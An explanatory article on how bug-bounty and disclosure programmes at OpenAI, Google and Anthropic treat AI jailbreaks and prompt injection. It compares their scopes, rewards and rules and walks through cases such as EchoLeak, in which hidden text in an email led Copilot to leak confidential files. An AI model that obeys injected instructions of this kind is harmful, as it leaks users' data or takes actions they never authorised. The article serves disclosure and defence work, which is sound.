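# Vulnerability disclosure for AI jailbreaks: why safety bypasses often fall outside bug-bounty scopes

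## Bug bounties, disclosure and jailbreaks: basic concepts

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a product's maker about a security flaw so that the maker can fix it before someone abuses it. Software companies and governments publish channels for reporting flaws, and some pay for the reports. Developers of large AI models have similar channels, but their public programmes usually exclude jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The exclusion is based on ideas from computer security and model safety, two fields that use some of the same words differently.

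### What counts as a vulnerability

Suppose an online shop displays each order at a web address that ends in a number, and a customer who changes the number sees a stranger's order. This is a vulnerability because someone can read what the shop meant to keep private, even though nothing has crashed and the page works exactly as coded. Security staff would class this as a breach of confidentiality, which means control over who can read data. They also recognise two other kinds of harm, to integrity (someone alters data or a system without permission) and to availability (the system stops working for the people who need it).

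Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* covers a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms one of those properties when someone exploits it, and the usual fix is a change to the code. NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions, including a wider one that covers any software mistake that causes unintended behaviour. US law also has a wider definition, which covers any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help to defeat a "security control". The *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cites that definition as part of the agency's legal authority. The choice of definition hardly matters for the online shop, but it can decide whether a model writing something its developer forbade counts as a vulnerability.

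### Disclosure programmes and bug bounties

A vulnerability disclosure programme is an organisation's published channel and rules for outsiders to report flaws, with or without payment. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (September 2020) made such programmes compulsory for US federal agencies. It gave each agency 180 days to publish a policy stating which systems outsiders may test, what kinds of testing it allows and where to send reports. Agencies must accept anonymous reports and may ask reporters to stay silent only for a reasonable, limited time. CISA reasoned that people who find a flaw but see no official channel may give up or look for a staff member's private contact details, and that if nobody answers, they may publish the flaw to force a repair.

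A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for reports that qualify. Payment attracts people who would not otherwise have looked for vulnerabilities, but CISA has warned that it can also bring in more poor reports. It also tends to narrow the programme, because an organisation that has promised to pay needs to know in advance what it might have to pay for. HackerOne, which hosts both paid and unpaid programmes, says in its guide *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* that an unpaid programme lets a business open more of its systems to testing, while a bounty usually has set targets and reward tiers.

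A programme's scope is the list of systems and kinds of flaw that it accepts reports about. Staff triage incoming reports by checking whether each one is valid, how severe the flaw is and who should repair it. CISA required agencies to set target times for acknowledging, assessing and resolving reports, and to decide beforehand how to handle those that are out of scope.

A safe-harbour clause is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the stated rules. In its version, CISA promises to treat such research as authorised and not to recommend or pursue legal action. But CISA judges whether a researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the policy, so the protection is weakest where the policy is vague. Someone who tests a system outside the policy's scope may lose the legal protection as well as the reward.

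### Coordinated and full disclosure

After the maker has the report, there remains the matter of when the public should hear. In coordinated disclosure the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims to have the agency, the vendor and the reporter all publish at the same time. In full disclosure the finder publishes the flaw with its details without waiting for the developer. (The phrase has a looser use too: in a news summary quoted by Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, it means the release of complete details once a deadline has run out.)

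The customary disclosure deadline is 90 days, and its best-documented form is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. A vendor has 90 days from the report to release a patch. If it does, the team withholds the details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch; if the patch comes out on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details anyway, although it may grant up to 14 extra days when a patch is nearly ready. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. In July 2025, the team also began a trial of naming the vendor and the affected product within about a week of each report, without the technical details (Willis, 2025).

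Google Project Zero adopted disclosure deadlines after letting vendors choose the disclosure date had produced disappointing results. Its researchers had followed that model, which the team calls coordinated disclosure, for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). With deadlines in force, only 95 of 2,131 flaws had become public without a patch by July 2025. The count is the team's own, and a Google team has more leverage than a lone researcher. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline.

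One objection to publishing an unrepaired flaw is that it helps attackers, and CISA makes a version of this argument in the directive. Project Zero replies that it typically reveals one part of a longer exploit chain, and that an attacker able to build the rest could usually have managed without the report. This is a reasonable argument about software bugs, but it applies less easily to a flaw whose whole exploit may be a piece of text.

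Project Zero has a separate rule for vendors that call a report invalid or decline to fix the flaw. In those cases, Project Zero makes the report public immediately and treats the issue as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss.

### CVE and CVSS

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own number, so that a vendor, a customer and a newspaper know they mean the same flaw. There were 48,171 entries for 2025, according to a Cisco engineer's figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

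Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign CVE numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules' definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second, which leaves much more room for interpretation, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy". The vendor normally gets the first chance to assign a number, and other CNAs should accept its finding that a vulnerability exists. CNAs must not reject a flaw merely because the product is an AI system.

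A flaw in a chatbot may never reach the CVE catalogue. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers, where hosted chatbots run. The lack of a number is therefore weak evidence that a hosted model had no flaw. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received temporary authority to assign CVE numbers. This has limited relevance to chatbot flaws, because Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* describes the authority as covering flaws that the companies' models discover in certain software.

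The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and those from 9.0 upwards as critical in the two current versions. The score measures severity, not risk, so a critical flaw in a program that almost nobody runs may be less urgent than a medium one in a program that every bank uses. Triage teams use the scores to decide what to repair first. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in mid-2026, when several companies began to draft one.

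### The layers that protect a model

Developers train a language model to follow instructions and have to teach it separately which ones to refuse. No single safeguard is reliable, so they combine several, an approach called defence in depth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards around Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026 with unusually strict limits on hacking tasks.

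Developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline dangerous requests. They also use safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that check requests and outputs and block those that look harmful. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful content and sometimes block harmless content, so Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to let through only requests that look clearly safe. This blocks many requests that are probably innocent, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin. As a result, users have some harmless questions refused, including some about routine coding and debugging.

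*Explained*, a November 2026 article by Kumari in the newspaper *Business Standard*, reports that Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers against 10,000 jailbreak prompts. By the company's own measurement, the attackers' success rate fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, which means about 440 prompts still got through.

Other layers that Anthropic lists deal with people and accounts. They include access controls, which restrict who can use a model or a capability, and offline monitoring, in which the company reviews past use for signs of misuse. Monitoring can't take back an answer that a user already has, but it can reveal an account whose requests look alarming only when viewed together.

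### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they get past these layers. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour or answer, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the jailbreak depends on the particular question or context, or reliably draws out forbidden answers whatever the user asks. Some narrow jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin and yield something the developer blocked out of caution. Anthropic placed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June 2026 in this minor group, though it was judging its own product.

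Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and thinks someone will probably find universal ones for Fable 5 eventually. It also acknowledges that ordinary software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. A programmer can correct the line of code that exposed the shop's orders, then test that the fix worked. Training a classifier to catch one jailbreak makes that technique fail only most of the time, and may also block some harmless requests.

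Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (whoever built the product around the model). In direct injection, the attacker types the input, as when a customer gets a shop's support bot to ignore the shop's instructions. In indirect, or third-party, injection, the input is in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the person using the model may not know it is there.

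A jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards against harmful output, while a prompt injection changes whose instructions the model follows. The same text can be both a jailbreak and an injection. Even when it isn't, a direct injection can look just like a jailbreak, because in both cases a user types something odd and gets an answer the product's makers did not want.

### Three cases

Three invented cases show how the security and safety vocabularies come apart:

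- **Case A.** A user gets a chatbot to be rude.
- **Case B.** A user finds one prompt that unlocks detailed harmful help across many questions.
- **Case C.** Text hidden in an email makes another person's assistant leak that person's mail.

A conventional security team would recognise case C as a vulnerability. An outsider obtains private mail he had no right to read, and the victim was simply using the product as intended. This is a loss of confidentiality, much like the stranger's order in the online shop, and it fits the CVE Program's first example of a security impact, an increase in an attacker's access. The team that built the assistant can fix the flaw by restricting what it may send or requiring the owner's approval first. According to CVE Board minutes, the Board's AI working group similarly found that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. One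 CVE record of this general type, republished by CIRCL, describes a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, which a researcher reported through the company's bug bounty.

Case A would stop at triage. The user has gained no access and nobody else has lost any, and under the CVE rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The rudeness might still meet the broadest of NIST's definitions, since it is unintended behaviour in software.

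Case B is difficult because the prompt is a universal jailbreak, and the help it unlocks could do far more damage than one leaked mailbox, but that damage happens outside the developer's systems. The developer's servers keep running, no customer's data escapes, and the user has only received text on his own account. One CVE rule also counts heavily against case B, since a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally qualify as a vulnerability. A safety classifier fits that description, according to Anthropic's own account of what classifiers can do. Most conventional teams would therefore send the report to whoever handles model safety, though they may not know who that is.

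They could defend the opposite decision. The same rule has exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific flaw in its implementation, and a single prompt that works on nearly everything might be evidence of either. A classifier is arguably a "security control" under the US statute, and the developer's ban on harmful output is arguably a security policy. Both readings depend on whether "security" includes protecting outsiders from the output a product gives its own user. If a developer decided that it did and declared case B a vulnerability, the other numbering authorities should normally accept that, so the outcome depends heavily on what developers write in their own programme rules.

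## What public bug-bounty rules say about jailbreaks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all exclude jailbreaks from their public bug bounties and ask people to report them another way. OpenAI has excluded them since it opened its first programme in 2023, and Google since it published its first criteria for AI flaws later that year. Both have since raised their rewards, and OpenAI has added a separate programme for safety problems, which also excludes jailbreaks.

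### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts such programmes, with rewards from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* noted that researchers had recently bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and made it write malicious code. The new programme would not pay for that, because it excluded any issue with the content of prompts and responses unless the issue also had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope.

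On a version of the Bugcrowd page from before March 2025, OpenAI introduces this rule with a line in capitals telling readers to stop and not to skim. Its examples of out-of-scope issues begin with "Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses", followed by getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things and write malicious code. OpenAI also excludes hallucinations, such as when the model makes up a secret or pretends to be a computer running commands. ChatGPT can in fact run code, but it does so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where this is an intended feature. Anyone who claims to have run code outside the sandbox has to include technical details that show which machine it ran on, apparently because OpenAI expected many reports from people who had only persuaded a chatbot to act as though they had hacked it.

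The page's one exception for model-safety work is that OpenAI may reward academic research in "very limited cases", which researchers should submit as papers. A study of jailbreaks could therefore earn a reward at OpenAI's discretion, but a report of a single jailbreak could not.

The programme's confidentiality rule drew criticism at launch. Researchers had to keep vulnerability details secret until OpenAI authorised disclosure, which it aimed to do within 90 days of the report. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements for pay that isn't guaranteed.

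OpenAI has since raised its security rewards twice. On 26 March 2025 it increased the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 for what its *Security on the path to AGI* calls exceptional and differentiated critical findings. On 2 November 2026 it mainly raised the ordinary rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base maximum for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, but bonuses for good reports and loyalty to the programme can bring the total to about $172,000.

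Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives the exact figure as $171,925 and describes it as OpenAI's illustrative example. No one had received that sum when OpenAI announced it. In another of the company's examples, the reward for a conventional security vulnerability, one that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, goes from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses.

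OpenAI makes the same exclusion in its policy of 20 November 2025 on CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It classes jailbreaks and hallucinations as "AI model safety vulnerabilities" but excludes them from the policy, so it does not assign them CVE numbers. It refers people who find them to "dedicated channels", which the policy does not name.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

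For almost three years, OpenAI's public bounty had no general category for harmful behaviour that was not also a security flaw. OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March to fill that gap. It accepts reports of meaningful abuse and safety risks even when they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, but jailbreaks are out of scope.

The programme accepts three categories of problem:

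- **Agentic risks.** These arise in products that act on a user's behalf, such as a browser that fills in forms, and in tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. The category covers attacker text that hijacks another person's agent, provided that the attack works at least half the time. It also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and other harmful actions if the report shows plausible and material harm.
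- **OpenAI's proprietary information.** A model might, for example, give away confidential details related to its reasoning.
- **Account and platform integrity.** This includes ways to evade a ban, to get past controls on automated use or to make an account look more trustworthy than it is.

The first category makes it hard to tell which reports the programme covers. If a user gets round an agent's safeguards and has it do something harmful to a stranger, the report might qualify if the harm is plausible and material, because an OpenAI product took the harmful action. If the user had got the same model to write instructions for that act instead, OpenAI would probably class the report as a jailbreak, even if the same safeguard failed in both cases.

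OpenAI's other statements about jailbreaks in the announcement are hard to reconcile. In one sentence, OpenAI puts jailbreaks out of scope without qualification and mentions private campaigns for certain kinds of harm. Later, it excludes "general content-policy bypasses" only when they have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact, and gives rude language and easily searchable information as examples, which suggests that a bypass with a real impact might be in scope. An exception between these two passages lets OpenAI reward flaws outside the listed categories case by case, but only if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", meaning specific fixes OpenAI could make.

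The second condition, which requires a discrete fix, is hard for a jailbreak to meet. OpenAI explained the exclusion on the older Bugcrowd page by saying that model-safety issues are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly. If that is true of jailbreaks in general, very few could qualify for the exception. A finder would have to show that a particular jailbreak depended on something unusually specific, such as a filter that failed to check one kind of input.

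Researchers may earn up to $7,500 from OpenAI's safety bug-bounty programme, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The top reward requires a report that describes a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommends clear steps or mitigations. When the safety programme opened, the top base reward in OpenAI's security programme was already more than 13 times as large.

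The gap between the maximum rewards is wider than the gap in what most people earn. A few days after the launch, Digit.fyi found that the safety programme had rewarded two reports and paid an average of $500. The security programme had averaged $590.95 over the previous three months. Two reports are too few to establish a typical reward, and the figures predate the November 2026 increase. The security programme was also much more established, having rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

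### Google's criteria and its AI programme

Google already had a bounty for misuse that did not depend on a conventional security flaw, and much of what its rules say would also describe a jailbreak well. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage because it lacks sufficient guardrails. One example is a way to post enough fake reviews on Google Maps to change a listing's rating without Google's systems detecting it. The technique qualifies, but a report that a particular business has fake reviews does not. Google also says that the solution to an abuse risk is often to add protections and keep the feature.

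However, Google left jailbreaks out when it extended this programme to AI. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced the bounty for generative AI on 26 October 2023, and Google published a table of what it would accept. It accepted reports of some prompt attacks, including hidden injections that change a victim's account and injections into tools whose output leads to decisions about victims. It also accepted attacks that expose a product's initial instructions, but only if those instructions contain sensitive information. It rejected reports of using a product to generate forbidden, misleading or false content "in your own session", and gave jailbreaks as the example.

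The table also covers attacks on the model itself. Google would reward someone for extracting sensitive private text from a model's training data, or the exact weights of a confidential model (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves). It would not reward someone for recovering public text or approximating the weights. Hidden triggers that make a model misbehave qualified only if the output changed a victim's account or data.

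Google's table also excluded potentially harmful uses of AI that are already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that is available online. That would disqualify many jailbreaks even without the own-session rule. But another row accepted cases in which an adversary can reliably make a "security control" misclassify something, if the error could be used maliciously. If a safety classifier counts as such a control, a jailbreak that reliably bypasses it might qualify. The table does not rule out this reading, but the explicit rule against jailbreaks makes it unlikely to succeed.

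The March 2025 version of Google's abuse rules kept these AI criteria, with rewards from $100 to $13,337. The amount depended on the attack's probability and likely harm. A report of an attack with low probability and low impact earned a credit in Google's hall of fame but no money.

On 6 October 2025, Google announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP) and moved AI issues into it from the abuse programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. By then, researchers had earned more than $430,000 for reports about Google's AI products. Google's security managers acknowledged that the scope of those rewards had not always been clear, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported.

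Google's new programme groups products into three tiers. The flagship tier includes AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. The standard tier includes AI Studio, Jules and the non-core Workspace applications, and the "other" tier covers most other AI integrations. The largest base reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The same kind of attack on a standard product earns up to $15,000. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in those two tiers and up to $10,000 in the third. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a payment to $30,000.

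Google's reward programme still excludes jailbreaks, along with what Google calls alignment issues. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection as excluded too, although Google pays for reports of several of its possible effects, including account changes and leaked data. Google says a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with content.

Researchers reporting to Google's AI VRP no longer have to decide whether an issue counts as abuse or security, because a single panel reviews both kinds of report and awards the highest amount available under either category. OpenAI's safety and security teams can similarly pass reports between their two programmes. Both companies give less help with jailbreaks, which they expect the researcher to recognise and report through a different channel.

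Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its separate open-source bounty programme from 1 October 2026, because it was receiving more automated submissions, most of them invalid. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) says Google promised an update in early 2027.

Google has also decided to automatically publish some rewarded reports, at least 30 days after the fix. Google's *Expanding Transparency* applies this policy to reports in the Google & Alphabet VRP, its general programme, that researchers submit from 1 December 2026 and that earn at least $10,000. Jailbreak reports earn no reward, so they would not qualify even if Google extended the policy to the AI VRP.

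### Anthropic's public programme

Anthropic runs its public bug bounty on HackerOne. The 7 May 2026 version of its policy limits the programme to vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people who find a jailbreak to email a separate address with enough detail for its staff to reproduce it.

The same policy accepts reports of some safeguard bypasses. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands, and Anthropic treats a bypass of that prompt as a vulnerability. It warns that it may close new reports as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. The prompt protects the user's computer from the agent, whereas the safeguards that a jailbreak defeats mostly protect other people from the user, and Anthropic handles those failures elsewhere.

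Anthropic may pay $100 for a security report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, but it doesn't pay for jailbreaks under the same programme. It has a separate, application-only programme for universal jailbreaks. Since May 2025, it has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or other public sites if they elicit information about biological threats, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

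The three companies' rules compare as follows. Each top reward is for flaws that the programme accepts, so an ordinary jailbreak does not qualify for it.

| Programme | Date | Treatment of jailbreaks | Top reward | Other channel offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Opened April 2023; rewards raised March 2025 and November 2026 | Out of scope without a verifiable security impact | $20,000 at launch; $100,000 from March 2025; about $172,000 with bonuses from November 2026 | Form for feedback on model behaviour |
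| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | 25 March 2026 | Out of scope; case-by-case exception for flaws with a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix | $7,500 | Private campaigns, by application |
| Google generative-AI criteria, under the abuse programme | 26 October 2023 | Out of scope in the user's own session | $13,337 in the March 2025 rules | Dedicated channel for content issues |
| Google AI VRP, as reported by SecurityWeek and TechRadar | October 2025 | Out of scope | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | In-product feedback |
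| Anthropic public bounty | Policy of 7 May 2026 | Out of scope | Not stated in the policy | Email address for model-safety issues; separate programme for universal jailbreaks |

### Payment, reporting and permission

"Out of scope" can mean that a report earns no money, that the programme will not receive it, or that the researcher had no permission to test. OpenAI's older Bugcrowd page addresses each separately. It says that model issues earn no reward and must be reported through OpenAI's feedback form rather than Bugcrowd. Its safe harbour still covers research on model issues, provided it follows the policy, so researchers who complied had OpenAI's permission to look for jailbreaks.

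Google's rules are less explicit about permission. Google asks people to keep reporting jailbreaks through in-product feedback, but that request does not commit it to protecting the people who send reports. The abuse programme's rules required researchers to target only their own accounts and to break no laws. A jailbreak in one's own session meets the first condition, but the rules did not specify whether Google would treat the attempt as authorised research or as misuse of the product.

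Anthropic's policy leaves a similar uncertainty because it does not specify whether its safe harbour covers jailbreaks. The safe harbour applies to good-faith efforts to research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy. Anthropic invites emails about jailbreaks but places them outside a vulnerability programme. A cautious researcher would want written confirmation that the safe harbour applies before testing.

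People can still report jailbreaks through the alternative channels. Google's in-product reports should include the model, the context and other metadata, so that staff can see what produced the answer. OpenAI says its researchers use reports from the feedback form to improve the model. Anthropic has published more than one address for these reports. Its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices, directs Claude users to the user-safety team, while its bounty policy lists an address for model bugs.

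These channels come with fewer promises than a bug bounty. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and to do its best to keep the reporter informed. It also invites people to email it jailbreaks, but doesn't make them the same promises. Under Google's abuse rules, the team could answer only abuse-related vulnerability reports. OpenAI credited the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in code or configuration. If OpenAI responded to a jailbreak by retraining the model, it could reasonably decide that this didn't count as such a change. Someone who reports a jailbreak may therefore get no public credit and never learn whether the report made a difference.

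### Cases A and B under the rules

The user in case A, who gets a chatbot to be rude, would earn nothing from OpenAI or Google. OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what its safety programme excludes, and its security programme had already ruled out getting the model to say bad things. Google would class the rudeness as a content issue in the user's own session. The user could still send feedback, which either company might find useful but neither would have reason to treat as urgent.

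Case B, in which one prompt gets the model to give detailed harmful help on many questions, is harder to classify. OpenAI's security bounty would reject it, because the bounty explicitly excludes getting the model to explain how to do bad things and the prompt gives nobody access to a protected system. The Safety Bug Bounty has no category for it either. But OpenAI's stated reasons for rejecting weak jailbreaks do not apply, because the answers are detailed and harmful, and a finder could show that a search engine does not readily provide them.

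The finder could therefore ask OpenAI to use its case-by-case exception. SecurityWeek reports that the programme's rules cover design and implementation flaws that could lead to material harm, including those that let someone bypass abuse protections. A universal jailbreak fits this description well. But the exception also requires a direct path to "user harm", and in case B the user is the person receiving the help, while the likely victims are other people. OpenAI could read the phrase to include harm done by users. Even then, the finder would have to propose a discrete fix, which is hard for a prompt that works on almost everything. OpenAI would most likely refuse, since it could easily point to the unqualified sentence excluding jailbreaks.

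The finder has less room to argue under Google's rules. Under the 2023 criteria, the finder might argue that the prompt reliably defeats a security control and that Google rewarded general techniques for abusing its other products. The rule on jailbreaks in one's own session is more specific, however, and would probably prevail. The finder's argument has been even weaker since October 2025, because the AI VRP mostly requires an effect on a victim's account, data or AI environment, the theft of model parameters, or a persistent loss of service. It does accept attacks that enable server-side features without authorisation, but that more naturally describes getting a restricted product function than getting a forbidden answer. Google would direct the finder to in-product feedback, as it does the user in case A.

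OpenAI may reward a jailbreak if it produces harmful answers about biology. The finder could apply to a private programme that has offered $50,000 since July for a universal jailbreak that defeats the company's biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026).

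## When prompt injection counts as a security flaw

OpenAI and Google pay for some prompt injections through the same public programmes that reject jailbreaks. An attacker may use much the same wording for either, and researchers often mix the two terms. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in a Microsoft product, includes a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak among its examples of prompt injection. Triage staff therefore cannot separate the two by technique and have to look at what an attack did and whom it affected.

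### Three questions behind the rules

Whether a programme accepts a report depends largely on who supplied the text, who is harmed and which permission the attacker violated. Neither OpenAI nor Google presents these questions as a test, but the answers account for most of what the two companies accept. In case C, where text hidden in an email makes someone's assistant leak that person's mail, the sender supplied the text, the mailbox owner is harmed, and the sender obtains mail he had no right to see. In case B, where one prompt gets the model to give detailed harmful help, the user wrote the text and any victims are strangers outside the product. He has broken the developer's rule about what the model may write, but he hasn't accessed anyone else's data or account.

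Permission is the hardest of these to settle. An assistant has to read incoming email to be useful, so anyone may send it text, but this doesn't entitle the sender to give it instructions. A language model receives the user's request and the sender's message together, as text. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the security company Aim Security, described this mixture of trusted and untrusted data as the basic design flaw of AI agents.

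An identifiable victim also makes a report easier to assess. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says one reason for excluding jailbreaks is that they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard for staff to judge. A December 2025 version of Microsoft's Copilot bounty similarly required vulnerabilities to have a "direct and demonstrable impact" on customers' security, and offered $100 to $30,000 for them.

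### OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold

Under the rule OpenAI published on 25 March 2026, a prompt injection qualifies for the Safety Bug Bounty if an attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The finder must be able to reproduce this at least 50 per cent of the time. Researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

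The threshold addresses a problem that ordinary software flaws rarely pose. A model can respond differently to the same input under the same conditions, and Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a clear video. They then can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. If an attack works half the time, five attempts will all fail only about 3 per cent of the time, but if it works once in a hundred tries, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed.

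This makes reports easier to check, but an attack with a low success rate can still do harm. An attacker who emails 1,000 people, with a 10 per cent chance of hijacking each person's agent, can expect about 100 victims. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many trials a finder should run, which matters near the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 45 per cent has about an even chance of working in at least five of ten trials.

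### Google's "rogue actions"

SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program of October 2025 excludes prompt injections, but two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs are prompt injections. In one, which OODA Loop describes, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection makes a model summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker's account. The exclusion therefore appears to apply to direct injections, which users type into their own sessions, and to injections that have no further effect.

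Google classes the door example as a "rogue action", the first category in its list of AI bugs. A rogue action changes someone's account or data in a way that weakens their security or does something they did not want. An earlier flaw of this kind let a poisoned Google Calendar event open smart shutters and turn off the lights. The email example is data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider.

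Because Google sorts reports by their effects, a researcher needs to show both that Gemini followed hidden text and how this can harm a victim.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, send confidential information to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The attacker needed no account at the victim's organisation, and the victim did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack began only when the victim used Copilot and it drew on the email to answer a question. Copilot could then expose anything the victim was entitled to see, including emails and internal files.

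Aim reported the flaw privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles reports about Microsoft's products. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May, Gruss told Goldman. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft completed the repair later that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and the public record lists no known exploitation.

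Gruss put the total at five months, which he considered very long for such a flaw. He attributed some of the delay to the problem being new, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Even if Aim had sent its report on 31 January, Project Zero's standard 90-day deadline would have passed on 1 May, probably before the fix was complete. Aim chose to wait, so EchoLeak became an example of coordinated disclosure working, though slowly, for an AI product.

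Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, although Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and OpenAI generally assigns no numbers to flaws in hosted services. In the record, which GCVE (2025) republishes, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack was simple, needed no account and could cause a serious loss of confidentiality. Unlike NIST, Microsoft also judged that an attacker could alter some data and that the damage would spread beyond the vulnerable component. The second disagreement may depend on whether one regards Copilot and the files it reads as a single system.

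Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in general use. That is a strong claim, since only researchers are known to have exploited the flaw. But the critical rating shows that a major vendor will treat prompt injection as a severe vulnerability if a few sentences in an email can cause a data leak.

Microsoft has since patched other Copilot injection flaws found by the security company Varonis. It fixed one in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), and another in August, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Both attacks began with a link, and the August flaw let the link run a prompt in the victim's Copilot without their consent. An attacker may therefore have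 written a prompt that runs in a user's own session, so triage staff need to ask who wrote the prompt as well as where it ran.

### Reports that vendors declined

Vendors and researchers can agree on what an injection does but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. The security company FireTail reported to Google that an attacker could hide instructions in an email using characters that Gemini can read but people cannot see. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini could follow those instructions and present false information. Google declined to fix this, saying the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning deceiving a person into doing something harmful (quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*).

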